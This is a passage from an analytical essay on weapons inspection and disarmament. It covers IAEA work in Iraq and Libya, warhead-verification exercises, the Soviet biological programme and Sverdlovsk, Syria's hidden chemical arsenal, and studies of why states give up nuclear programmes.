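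The nuclear inspectors had more success in Iraq than UNSCOM's other teams because they had more evidence. By the end of 1992 they had accounted for the highly enriched material and destroyed most of the facilities. They obtained many more documents in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run the weapons programme, defected to Jordan. When inspections resumed in late 2002, the agency found no sign of a revived programme. It searched the records of trading companies and found that some suspicious aluminium tubes were for rockets, and that magnets that might have been used in enrichment machines were for loudspeakers. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003, and a large American search afterwards confirmed that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme.

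Kelley rejects the common view that Saddam Hussein was deliberately vague about his weapons to deter attack. He writes that by 2002 Iraqi officials were insisting that there was no nuclear programme and doing all they could to prove it. His evidence is strong for the nuclear side, where he worked, but weaker for chemical and biological weapons, where the destruction of 1991 had left the largest gaps.

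In 2014 Iraq reported that some kilograms of uranium compounds were in Mosul. The IAEA had apparently not known about them when it concluded that the country had no undeclared nuclear material. The quantity was too small to matter for a weapon, but the episode shows that inspectors can miss material even after two decades of unusually intrusive inspection.

### Libya

Libya had much less to give up. It had bought thousands of parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 Britain and other countries intercepted a large shipment. In December Libya disclosed the programme and a set of drawings for a nuclear weapon that Western intelligence agencies had not known about.

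Two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, carried out the weapons inspection in Libya in early 2004. They had one day with the drawings. They worked out what machine tools and explosives a country would need to build the device, and used that to choose which Libyan factories to visit. They saw about 20 sites and found no evidence that Libya had begun to make a weapon. But no government had briefed them, all the declared sites were within about 100 km of Tripoli, and they could not look elsewhere without a lead.

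The United States removed the centrifuge equipment, and the United States and Britain took custody of the drawings because the IAEA had nowhere secure enough to keep them. Libya refused to hand over government and financial papers. Kelley attributes this mostly to fear of exposing corruption. Libya stopped cooperating soon after the American and British governments declared themselves satisfied and sanctions ended. Other governments later drew conclusions from the overthrow of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

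| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the weapons inspections | The government's invitation | UN Security Council orders after a war | The government's consent, under foreign pressure |
| Field work, by Kelley's estimates | 30 person-days on weapons, hundreds on uranium | 3,000 person-days in 1991–95 | 30 person-days on weapons |
| Best evidence | Plant records, HEU and numbered parts | Seized documents and captured equipment | Centrifuge parts and weapon drawings |
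| What inspectors could not rule out | Surviving copies of the designs | Weapons missing from the undocumented destruction of 1991 | Copies of the drawings, or sites nobody had mentioned |

### Kelley's six lessons

Kelley draws six lessons from the three countries:

1. **Do not destroy evidence before analysing it.** The Action Team blew up Iraqi buildings because it feared it might soon have to leave. When it later asked what one of them had been for, the Iraqis replied that it must have known, since it had blown the building up.
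2. **Do not give away rights, because they are hard to recover.** The IAEA may demand a special inspection of a suspicious site, but it has hardly ever done so. In Libya it stopped visiting missile factories because they held no nuclear material, although some had furnaces that could have melted uranium for a bomb.
3. **Send people with broad industrial experience.** In Libya the two inspectors could tell that a biological plant was not nuclear, but not what it was for.
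4. **Protect sensitive information.** Inspectors in Iraq showed their hosts American site maps. The Iraqis adopted the American building numbers and refused to say how they corresponded to the numbers in their own documents.
5. **Expect some people to resist even a successful result.** Environmental groups in France and Russia objected to taking back fuel containing HEU from Iraq, which they regarded as nuclear waste.
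6. **Keep the inspectors honest.** UNSCOM let some missile inspectors plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their mission. Kelley thinks this ruined its reputation, and the UN replaced it.

The advice to preserve evidence conflicts with the need to stop weapon designs from spreading. In South Africa, the inspectors themselves had asked for the log books to be destroyed. Sealed copies might have been a compromise. In Iraq in 2003, French specialists copied company hard drives twice, left one copy with the Iraqis under an IAEA seal, and calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. That method protects both sides against tampering. However, somebody would still have to guard any copies of weapon designs, and the IAEA had already lost its own files.

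### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

None of these inspectors had to confirm that an intact object was a nuclear weapon. South Africa had removed the HEU before they came, and neither Iraq nor Libya had finished a bomb. Inspectors checking cuts in a large arsenal would have to do this routinely, because a state could hand over a convincing dummy and keep the real warhead. They could detect a dummy by measuring the radiation from the object, but a detailed measurement can reveal what a real warhead contains, how much and in what arrangement. Nuclear states want to keep those details from each other, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help anyone else build a bomb.

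American officials met this difficulty as early as 1967, in an exercise called Field Test 34. Inspectors watched the dismantling of real and fake weapons under different levels of access. With more access, they were better at spotting fakes but also learned more secret information.

The best-known attempt to solve the problem was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA pursued from 1996 to 2002 so that the agency could verify material from dismantled American and Russian weapons. The agency's inspectors came from many countries and had no security clearance, so engineers developed "information barriers". A detector inside a closed system measures the object, a computer compares the readings with limits that both sides have agreed, and the inspector sees only a yes or a no. The system might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is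 weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a set amount.

With the barrier in place, both sides have to trust the machine, the owner not to have secrets leaked and the inspector not to be shown a pass that the owner has rigged. A plain lump of plutonium could also pass all three tests, so passing does not prove that the object is a weapon. The governments declared the initiative a success in 2002 but never put it into practice. Kelley writes that they thought the risk of leaks to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons was too great.

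Later exercises tested the procedures around such machines. Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 and held a mock inspection in Norway in 2009. Reversing their real roles, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so no real secrets were at risk. The inspectors used seals, photographs and escorted visits to track the object as their hosts dismantled it. These procedures could show that nobody had swapped the object, but not that it had been a genuine weapon at the start.

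The United States and Sweden joined Britain and Norway in the Quad partnership. In 2017 they ran an exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air force base, where a multinational team practised monitoring a mock weapon under the safety and security rules of a working military site. The exercise tested procedures with a cooperative host, so it gives little idea of how well a team would detect determined cheating.

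France and Germany focused on the dismantling step in an exercise called NuDiVe, held at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022. The inspectors stayed outside the room while the hosts took a mock warhead apart. The inspectors checked the room before and after, and used radiation detectors to monitor what went in and out. The organisers concluded that inspectors did not need to watch the most secret step to gain confidence that nobody had diverted nuclear material. As in Norway, radioactive sources stood in for the contents of a warhead. The method works only if the object that enters the room is a real warhead.

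## Later revelations: programmes that continued in secret

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so nobody could check the Soviet Union's biological programme as the IAEA later checked South Africa's bombs. Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme came from an accident, scientists who defected, and officials who spoke after the Soviet state collapsed. Official inquiries and changes of government also exposed smaller breaches in the United States and South Africa, and a large undeclared chemical arsenal in Syria.

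### A treaty without inspectors

The convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. States began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British proposal. The 1969 draft, however, had not included on-site inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the convention with four other security agreements and finds that the convention relies on consultation between states and voluntary exchanges of information.

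Nixon's renunciation probably weakened the demand for inspections. A government that still had its weapons could have refused to destroy them until Moscow agreed to let inspectors in. By April 1972 the US Army had almost finished destroying its stock, so Nixon had little left to bargain with. Moscow might have refused inspections whatever Washington offered, since it had opposed any separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States itself later rejected a proposal for verifying the convention because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information.

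### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet programme began in 1928. Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for a major war with the United States. They could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order, and a search for stockpiles alone would have missed this capacity.

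The reasons for the expansion are much less certain than its size. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the documents from the time are still classified and that the military officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny it. The Biopreparat scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had not been cleared to know about high-level decisions.

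Those scientists gave most of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West and apparently saw the military as the best source of money. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

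### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, but much of their evidence came second-hand from émigrés and doctors.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had urged Kissinger to give up the American weapons, for a review. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), he doubted the agencies' explanation. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their version in the United States and called it "completely plausible". The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. Meselson also kept asking to investigate in person, and in June 1992 the new Russian government let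 him bring a team.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. As Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe, the team worked from other evidence:

- The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, which it used to compensate their families. The team checked the names against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes.
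- Interviews with relatives and survivors helped to establish where 66 of the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19.
- Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, so these men could not have been exposed there any earlier.
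- Airport weather records showed that, between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.
- Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 km away.

Contaminated meat would not have produced a straight line of cases that matched the wind direction on a single day. Russian pathologists had also kept autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson accepted that the laboratory was the source, as the intelligence agencies had argued for more than a decade.

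The study established where the anthrax came from but not what the laboratory was using it for. Meselson thought the release was small enough that it might have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American specialists thought it was far larger. Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People from the programme later said the anthrax escaped because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

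### Defectors and denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989. (Zilinskas puts the defection in March, but Leitenberg and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, both give October.) Pasechnik told British officials how large Biopreparat was and that it was engineering new strains of disease. Until then, Western governments had badly underestimated the programme. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, its full size became known through senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

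Hoffman published Kremlin papers, collected by a Central Committee official, that record how the leadership responded. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict years of official denials, and the ministry withdrew the proposal. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze brought the written line "We have no biological weapons" to a meeting with his American counterpart.

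Leitenberg and Hoffman differ on how much the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme. Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew it was illegal and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Hoffman, more cautiously, finds Gorbachev's role unclear before 15 May 1990, when a colleague sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. From that date, at least, Gorbachev knew his denials were false. Hoffman also concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world.

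Leitenberg also writes that in November 1986 the Politburo began discussing a plan to destroy the Soviet Union's stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. Officials apparently began the destruction only in late 1989. The plan would have removed the evidence that inspectors could most easily recognise, while keeping the plants and scientists that could replace the stockpiles.

Western experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991, and they left more suspicious than before.

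### Yeltsin's admission

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true. In a newspaper interview that May he said, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He added that after the accident the head of the KGB had ordered the military to scrap its production facilities in Sverdlovsk, and that the military had moved the work to another region. According to Wampler and Blanton, a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan replaced the lost production.

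Yeltsin banned the programme by decree in April 1992, but defectors reported that it was still running. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised access to its military biological sites. Negotiations over the terms of the visits lasted from 1993 to 1996 and failed. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling and Yeltsin for losing interest. Yeltsin had also let the officers who had advised him to continue the programme keep their posts.

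Access to the civilian sites was much better. American and European aid paid to convert facilities belonging to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, and the visits that came with it satisfied outsiders that the work there had become legitimate. The three main military sites remained closed to outsiders. Under President Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again described the old programme as defensive. Leitenberg writes that nobody outside Russia knows whether or when the programme ended, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* also describes its dismantlement as uncertain.

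### Did Moscow think Nixon was bluffing?

Every biologist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been told at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The usual story was that Washington had closed its military laboratories and secretly moved the work to universities and companies.

American agencies had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. Leitenberg says that the National Security Council and the CIA found out about the operation only in early 1971, and that it ended by the middle of that year. By then the Soviet government was deciding whether to expand its own programme.

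Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue in their 2012 history that the false belief may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg has found no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, though this proves little because the papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had closed, even if they didn't tell the people below them. Smirnov had good reason to promote the story in any case, because Nixon's decision could have helped the colleagues who wanted to close his programme.

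The United States also missed an early chance to reassure Moscow. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former weapons laboratories that were due to become a cancer research centre. The conversion had barely started, so the visitors saw a building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

In September 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church revealed that a CIA unit had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, and a smaller amount of cobra venom, in a laboratory vault in Washington. The Soviet government thus learned that the American renunciation had been incomplete. Richard Helms, the agency's director when Nixon gave up toxin weapons in February 1970, testified that he had passed on the order orally, but nobody could produce a written record. The agency had rediscovered the toxin only that year.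 The quantity had no military importance, and there is no sign that Nixon or Helms wanted to keep it. But the CIA had no procedure for checking that its staff had obeyed, so a suspicious Soviet official could reasonably have asked what else remained.

### Was the American renunciation a mistake?

Critics of Nixon's decision can point out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were right about verification. The United States gave up its weapons, and with them its best means of bargaining for inspections, while its main rival built a much larger programme. For about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, Western governments could prove little about a violation involving dozens of sites. American allies bore most of the risk. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe.

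The main reply is that most of Nixon's advisers had thought the weapons of little use whatever the Soviet Union did, and later revelations about the Soviet programme did not make them more useful. Keeping them would probably not have stopped the Soviet Union from expanding its programme. It had worked on biological weapons throughout the years when the United States had them, and its generals tended to copy American technology. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a precedent in the American programme. If the United States had kept a programme and used genetic engineering in it, Smirnov would have had real evidence instead of rumours.

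This is a better defence of destroying the weapons than of the treaty. The United States could have destroyed its stock for its own reasons and still pressed for inspections, or at least refused to treat a Soviet signature as evidence of compliance. It could also have stopped its own agents from telling Moscow that the renunciation was false. Those failures did real harm, although nobody can say whether correcting them would have changed the Soviet decision. The treaty was still of some use because it made the Soviet programme illegal, which gave the American and British governments a firm basis for their protests once Pasechnik had given them proof.

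Soviet cheating would have been a much stronger argument against renunciation if the United States had depended on its biological weapons. Nixon kept nuclear and chemical weapons, so the United States could still have retaliated against a Soviet biological attack. A state that gave up its only deterrent based on an unverified promise would be taking a much greater risk.

### South Africa's Project Coast

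South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and violated it in the 1980s. Its chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, and worked through front companies. According to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, the country developed biological weapons and purportedly used them.

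The government closed the programme in the early 1990s, while it was dismantling its nuclear weapons. No international inspector checked the closure, because the biological weapons convention did not provide for inspections and the treaty banning chemical weapons took effect only in 1997. American and British diplomats privately pressed de Klerk and then Nelson Mandela to control what remained. They were especially worried about Basson, who had travelled to Libya. Mandela's government rehired him in 1995, partly to keep him from working abroad.

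In 1997 police arrested Basson on drug charges and recovered trunks of papers from the programme. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on Project Coast the following year. South Africans learned a good deal about what the scientists had done from the criminal case and the testimony, but these could not establish how much material the programme had made or whether all of it was gone.

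### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria faced inspectors from the start. In August 2013 its army killed an estimated 1,400 people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American attack, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared 26 locations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. An international operation removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by mid-2014, and specialists destroyed most of them abroad.

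The OPCW could confirm that Syria's declared chemicals were gone, but it never accepted the declaration as complete. Assad's forces used sarin again in 2017, at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, so they had either kept some of their capability or rebuilt it. The inspectors could question his government's answers but not force it to open every site.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa invited the inspectors in. By June 2026 the government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). In May the OPCW announced that its teams had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW suspected about 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared (Associated Press, 2026). The finds included rockets of the type used in Ghouta. They also included bombs of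 the type used in 2017, as Army Times reported in *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany puts the number of munitions at more than 70 and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. He wrote for a Syrian human rights group that had long documented Assad's crimes, but the evidence supports him. Weapons at several secret sites, together with chemicals and mixing equipment, are very hard to explain as an oversight.

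Syria began destroying the newly found weapons in September 2026, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the government's cooperation, as the state news agency reported in Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

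Even a willing government may be unable to account for everything it inherited. After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from extremists, and may have destroyed evidence. In March 2026 the OPCW had to evacuate its team because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the organisation, told Flatoff's magazine in May that he did not expect his country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration.

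## Comparisons of many cases: what predicts giving up, and what happened afterwards

A detailed history can explain why one government gave up a weapon, but it can't show whether others would do the same in similar circumstances. Political scientists have looked for patterns by comparing all the states that considered nuclear weapons, and other researchers have collected examples of restraint across technology. These comparisons cover many more decisions, but few involve an owner that already had the capability in service.

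### How far the states had got

Since the late 1930s, 31 countries have at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, which other researchers use as a source of data. Ten of them acquired weapons they could deliver. The study's two publishers disagree on how many launched a programme: Harvard's Belfer Center gives 17, while the James Martin Center's summary of Bleek gives 16. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count nine countries that have nuclear weapons now and one, South Africa, that dismantled them. Combining these figures gives the following breakdown:

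| Furthest point reached | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Explored a programme but never launched one | 14 or 15 |
| Launched a programme but never had a bomb | 6 or 7 |
| Acquired bombs and still have them | 9 |
| Acquired bombs and dismantled them | 1 |

Of the 31 states, 21 stopped before acquiring a bomb. Only one of the ten that acquired bombs gave them up. The ten exclude Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited their bombs from the Soviet Union. At least two thirds of the 21 never launched a programme. Statistical findings about "nuclear reversal" therefore come mostly from governments that dropped an idea or closed a few facilities, so they may not apply to a government with finished weapons.

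Some of the 21 may have had little to give up. Levite, a former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars often attributed an intention to build weapons to states that had little or no desire for them. He points out in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019) that states can have other reasons for nuclear work that looks military. If he is right, the datasets make giving up look easier than it is.

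Totals also depend on definitions. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of *Deproliferation Dynamics*, a seminar by the political scientist Rupal Mehta, three times as many states started and then stopped programmes as acquired weapons. In Bleek's figures, the ratio is about two to one, even if every exploration counts as a programme. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, ask why states give up "nuclear weapon activities", an even broader category.

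### Rewards, threats and the chance to restart

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), an early explanation of why they never appeared, Levite gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged states to hold back. He also warned that some of these states might change their minds. Later researchers tried to measure which policies worked.

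Mehta's book *Delaying Doomsday* (2019) combines statistics with case studies of India, Iran and North Korea. She argues that states are most likely to stop their nuclear weapons programs when other countries, mainly the United States, offer rewards that let leaders save face, and back the offer with sanctions and the threat of force. In the chapter *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, she adds that a change of leader can affect how well these inducements work. Vivek Thangam's review, *AU Press' Delaying Doomsday*, praises the evidence but objects that Mehta recorded sanctions only as present or absent, so measures against a few individuals counted the same as cutting off a whole industry from world trade. Thangam also notes that fear of attack is one reason states want nuclear weapons, so threats might encourage them to continue.

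In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics (2021) tested for that effect in states with active weapons programmes from 1945 to 2012. For each year, Petrovics recorded which of ten foreign policies a state faced, and whether its capacity to enrich uranium or extract plutonium grew or shrank the following year. Each laboratory scored one point, each pilot plant two and each industrial plant three. A fall in a state's total counted as roll-back and a rise as expansion.

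| Policy the state faced | How often it rolled back, without and with the policy | How often it expanded, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 5% and 12% | No harmful effect |
| Limited defence agreement | 6% and 13% | No harmful effect |
| Nuclear sanctions | 9% and 6% | 14% and 16% |
| Threat of military force | 8% and 8% | 14% and 23% |
| Military attack or confrontation | 6% and 9% | 10% and 16% |

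Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often backfires. Simple payments did not help either, since states that received foreign aid rolled back less often.

The result for threats is much weaker than it looks in percentages, because the data contain only 26 cases of a state facing a threat in a given year. States expanded their programmes after six of them. At the rate for states that faced no threat, they would have done so after about four, so the whole effect is roughly two cases. The results for cooperation have a different weakness, which is that governments tend to offer reactors and defence agreements to states they already trust, and to threaten those that seem most determined. Petrovics measured the response a year after the policy and controlled for each state's earlier behaviour, but neither step fully removes this problem.

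The measure also counts temporary pauses as successes. Iran closed facilities in 2003 during talks with European governments and reopened them in 2005, so it appears first as a case of roll-back and then of expansion. Because Petrovics counted plants, South Africa's closure of its pilot enrichment plant would count as roll-back, but its dismantling of six bombs would not.

Mehta and Petrovics agree that rewards help but disagree about threats, partly because Mehta studied rewards and punishments in combination while Petrovics estimated the effect of each separately. South Africa fits the finding about rewards, since its leaders expected dismantling to end the country's isolation.

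A state may also stop more readily if it knows it can start again. In 2016, Mattiacci and Jones modelled how likely states were to move between having no programme, pursuing weapons, acquiring them and reversing course. They found that states with nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, were more likely to pursue and acquire weapons but also more likely to reverse, because restarting would be easier for them. They also found that the non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections built around the NPT, discourages states from starting programmes but makes those that already have one less likely to stop. This may be because only the most determined governments start a programme once the regime is in place.

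If Mattiacci and Jones are right about latency, states often find it easiest to give up the capabilities they could most easily rebuild. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* defends such reversibility. After the Cold War the United States dismantled thousands of warheads but kept a modest reserve intact in storage, in case relations with Russia worsened. According to the article, the reserve helped the government make deep cuts. Keeping its HEU may also have made it easier for South Africa to give up its weapons, though officials mainly cited the uranium's commercial value. Demanding complete irreversibility could therefore make an owner less willing to dismantle anything.

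### Restraint in other technologies

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas lists about twenty delayed or abandoned technologies and groups them by apparent cause. The list extends well beyond weapons. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. The United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit as a backup for radio communications, then abandoned the project. Nobody built the bomb the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

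Readers of the essay objected that many of these technologies may simply have been poor. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. One critic found this very implausible, because batteries remained far inferior to petrol engines until recent advances in lithium-ion cells. Another reader replied that the explanations overlap, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and didn't need cranking by hand.

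Maas anticipated the general objection. He argues that when a state turns down a powerful technology because of risk, cost or moral concerns, people looking back tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. He accepts that some decision-makers did think a technology unworkable or redundant. His warning is useful, but showing that a particular technology was a good one requires evidence from the time about what decision-makers expected from it. For Orion and Safeguard, that evidence mostly supports the critics, because the officials who refused to fund the two projects expected little from them.

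AI Impacts, a research group, chose cases in which the rejected technology was clearly valuable. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group's table *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
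|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it needed |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local protests that became national movements |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but earn little credit for benefits |

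These are good examples of restraint by people who had something to gain. However, AI Impacts acknowledges in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that it is unclear who could have captured the value. A vaccine maker would not have earned most of the trillions that an earlier vaccine might have saved, so it had much less to gain than that total. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion.

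Some of the restraint was also fragile. Scientists avoided research on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Nuclear power is the closest of the three to dismantlement, because Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum and Germany decided in 2011 to close plants that were already supplying electricity. Unlike Safeguard, those plants still served their purpose, but both countries could get electricity from other sources.

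### Why a few cases cannot separate the causes

*Models of Nuclear Disarmament* (Sauer, 2024) describes two explanations for why states disarm. In the security model, they disarm when international tensions are low. The domestic politics model adds the influence of leaders, defence officials, peace movements and public opinion. Explaining South Africa's disarmament requires the second model, because its programme continued after the war in Angola ended and stopped only under a new president.

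The four best-documented cases can be scored on five possible causes. The scores are judgements based on the evidence about each decision.

| Possible cause | US biological weapons | South African bombs | Orion | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: the owner had little use for it or had a substitute | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Cost of continuing | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
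| Change of leader | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Outside pressure, including treaties | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Moral objection | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Weak |

Redundancy is strong in all four cases, so they cannot show whether an owner would give up something it still needed. The other causes overlap too much to separate. South Africa, for example, had a new leader and strong outside pressure at the same time. If each of the five causes were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four. Some scores are also debatable. A reader who believes de Klerk's account of his early doubts would score moral objection higher for South Africa.

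The table also leaves out owners who kept their weapons. If those owners faced the same conditions, the conditions can't explain why others gave theirs up. Adding every known case would help but introduce other errors, because secret cancellations are missing from the record and governments publicise their successes.

Comparing two similar decisions is more informative. In November 1969, Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. The leader and timing were the same, so neither explains the difference. Public anger doesn't explain it either, since chemical weapons had caused most of the scandals. The main difference was that Nixon's advisers thought chemical weapons were useful for deterrence and biological weapons were not. South Africa had the same bombs in early 1990 as in early 1989, but it had a new president. These comparisons suggest that low value makes it possible to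 give up a weapon, and that a new leader can determine when that happens. But there are only two comparisons, and political reform in South Africa began at the same time as the change of president.

### Ukraine and Libya

Critics of disarmament often cite what happened to Ukraine and Libya. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory. In 1994 it agreed to join the NPT and send the warheads to Russia. It had asked the United States for a binding security guarantee, but under the Budapest Memorandum it got only "assurances" from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its sovereignty. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

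Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, hoping for sanctions relief, international acceptance and guarantees of his own survival. He never received the guarantees, and by 2005 Libyan officials were complaining that they had been cheated. In 2011 rebels overthrew him with the help of NATO air strikes. During the conflict one of his sons called Libya's experience a lesson for any country that trusted the West.

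Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, argues that in such cases states gain by building nuclear weapons and endanger themselves by giving them up. North Korean officials said after the attack on Libya that Gaddafi had been wrong to disarm, and Iran's leaders said much the same. North Korea kept its weapons, won economic concessions and has faced no serious attempt to overthrow its government.

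These governments' actions support the argument less well than their statements do. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell, so his fate can only have confirmed a choice it had already made. Iran criticised Gaddafi in 2011, but Libya's example did not make an agreement impossible. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme and international inspections in return for relief from sanctions that were damaging its economy. President Donald Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's experience is better evidence for Högklint than Libya's, because the United States abandoned its agreement with Iran while it was still new.

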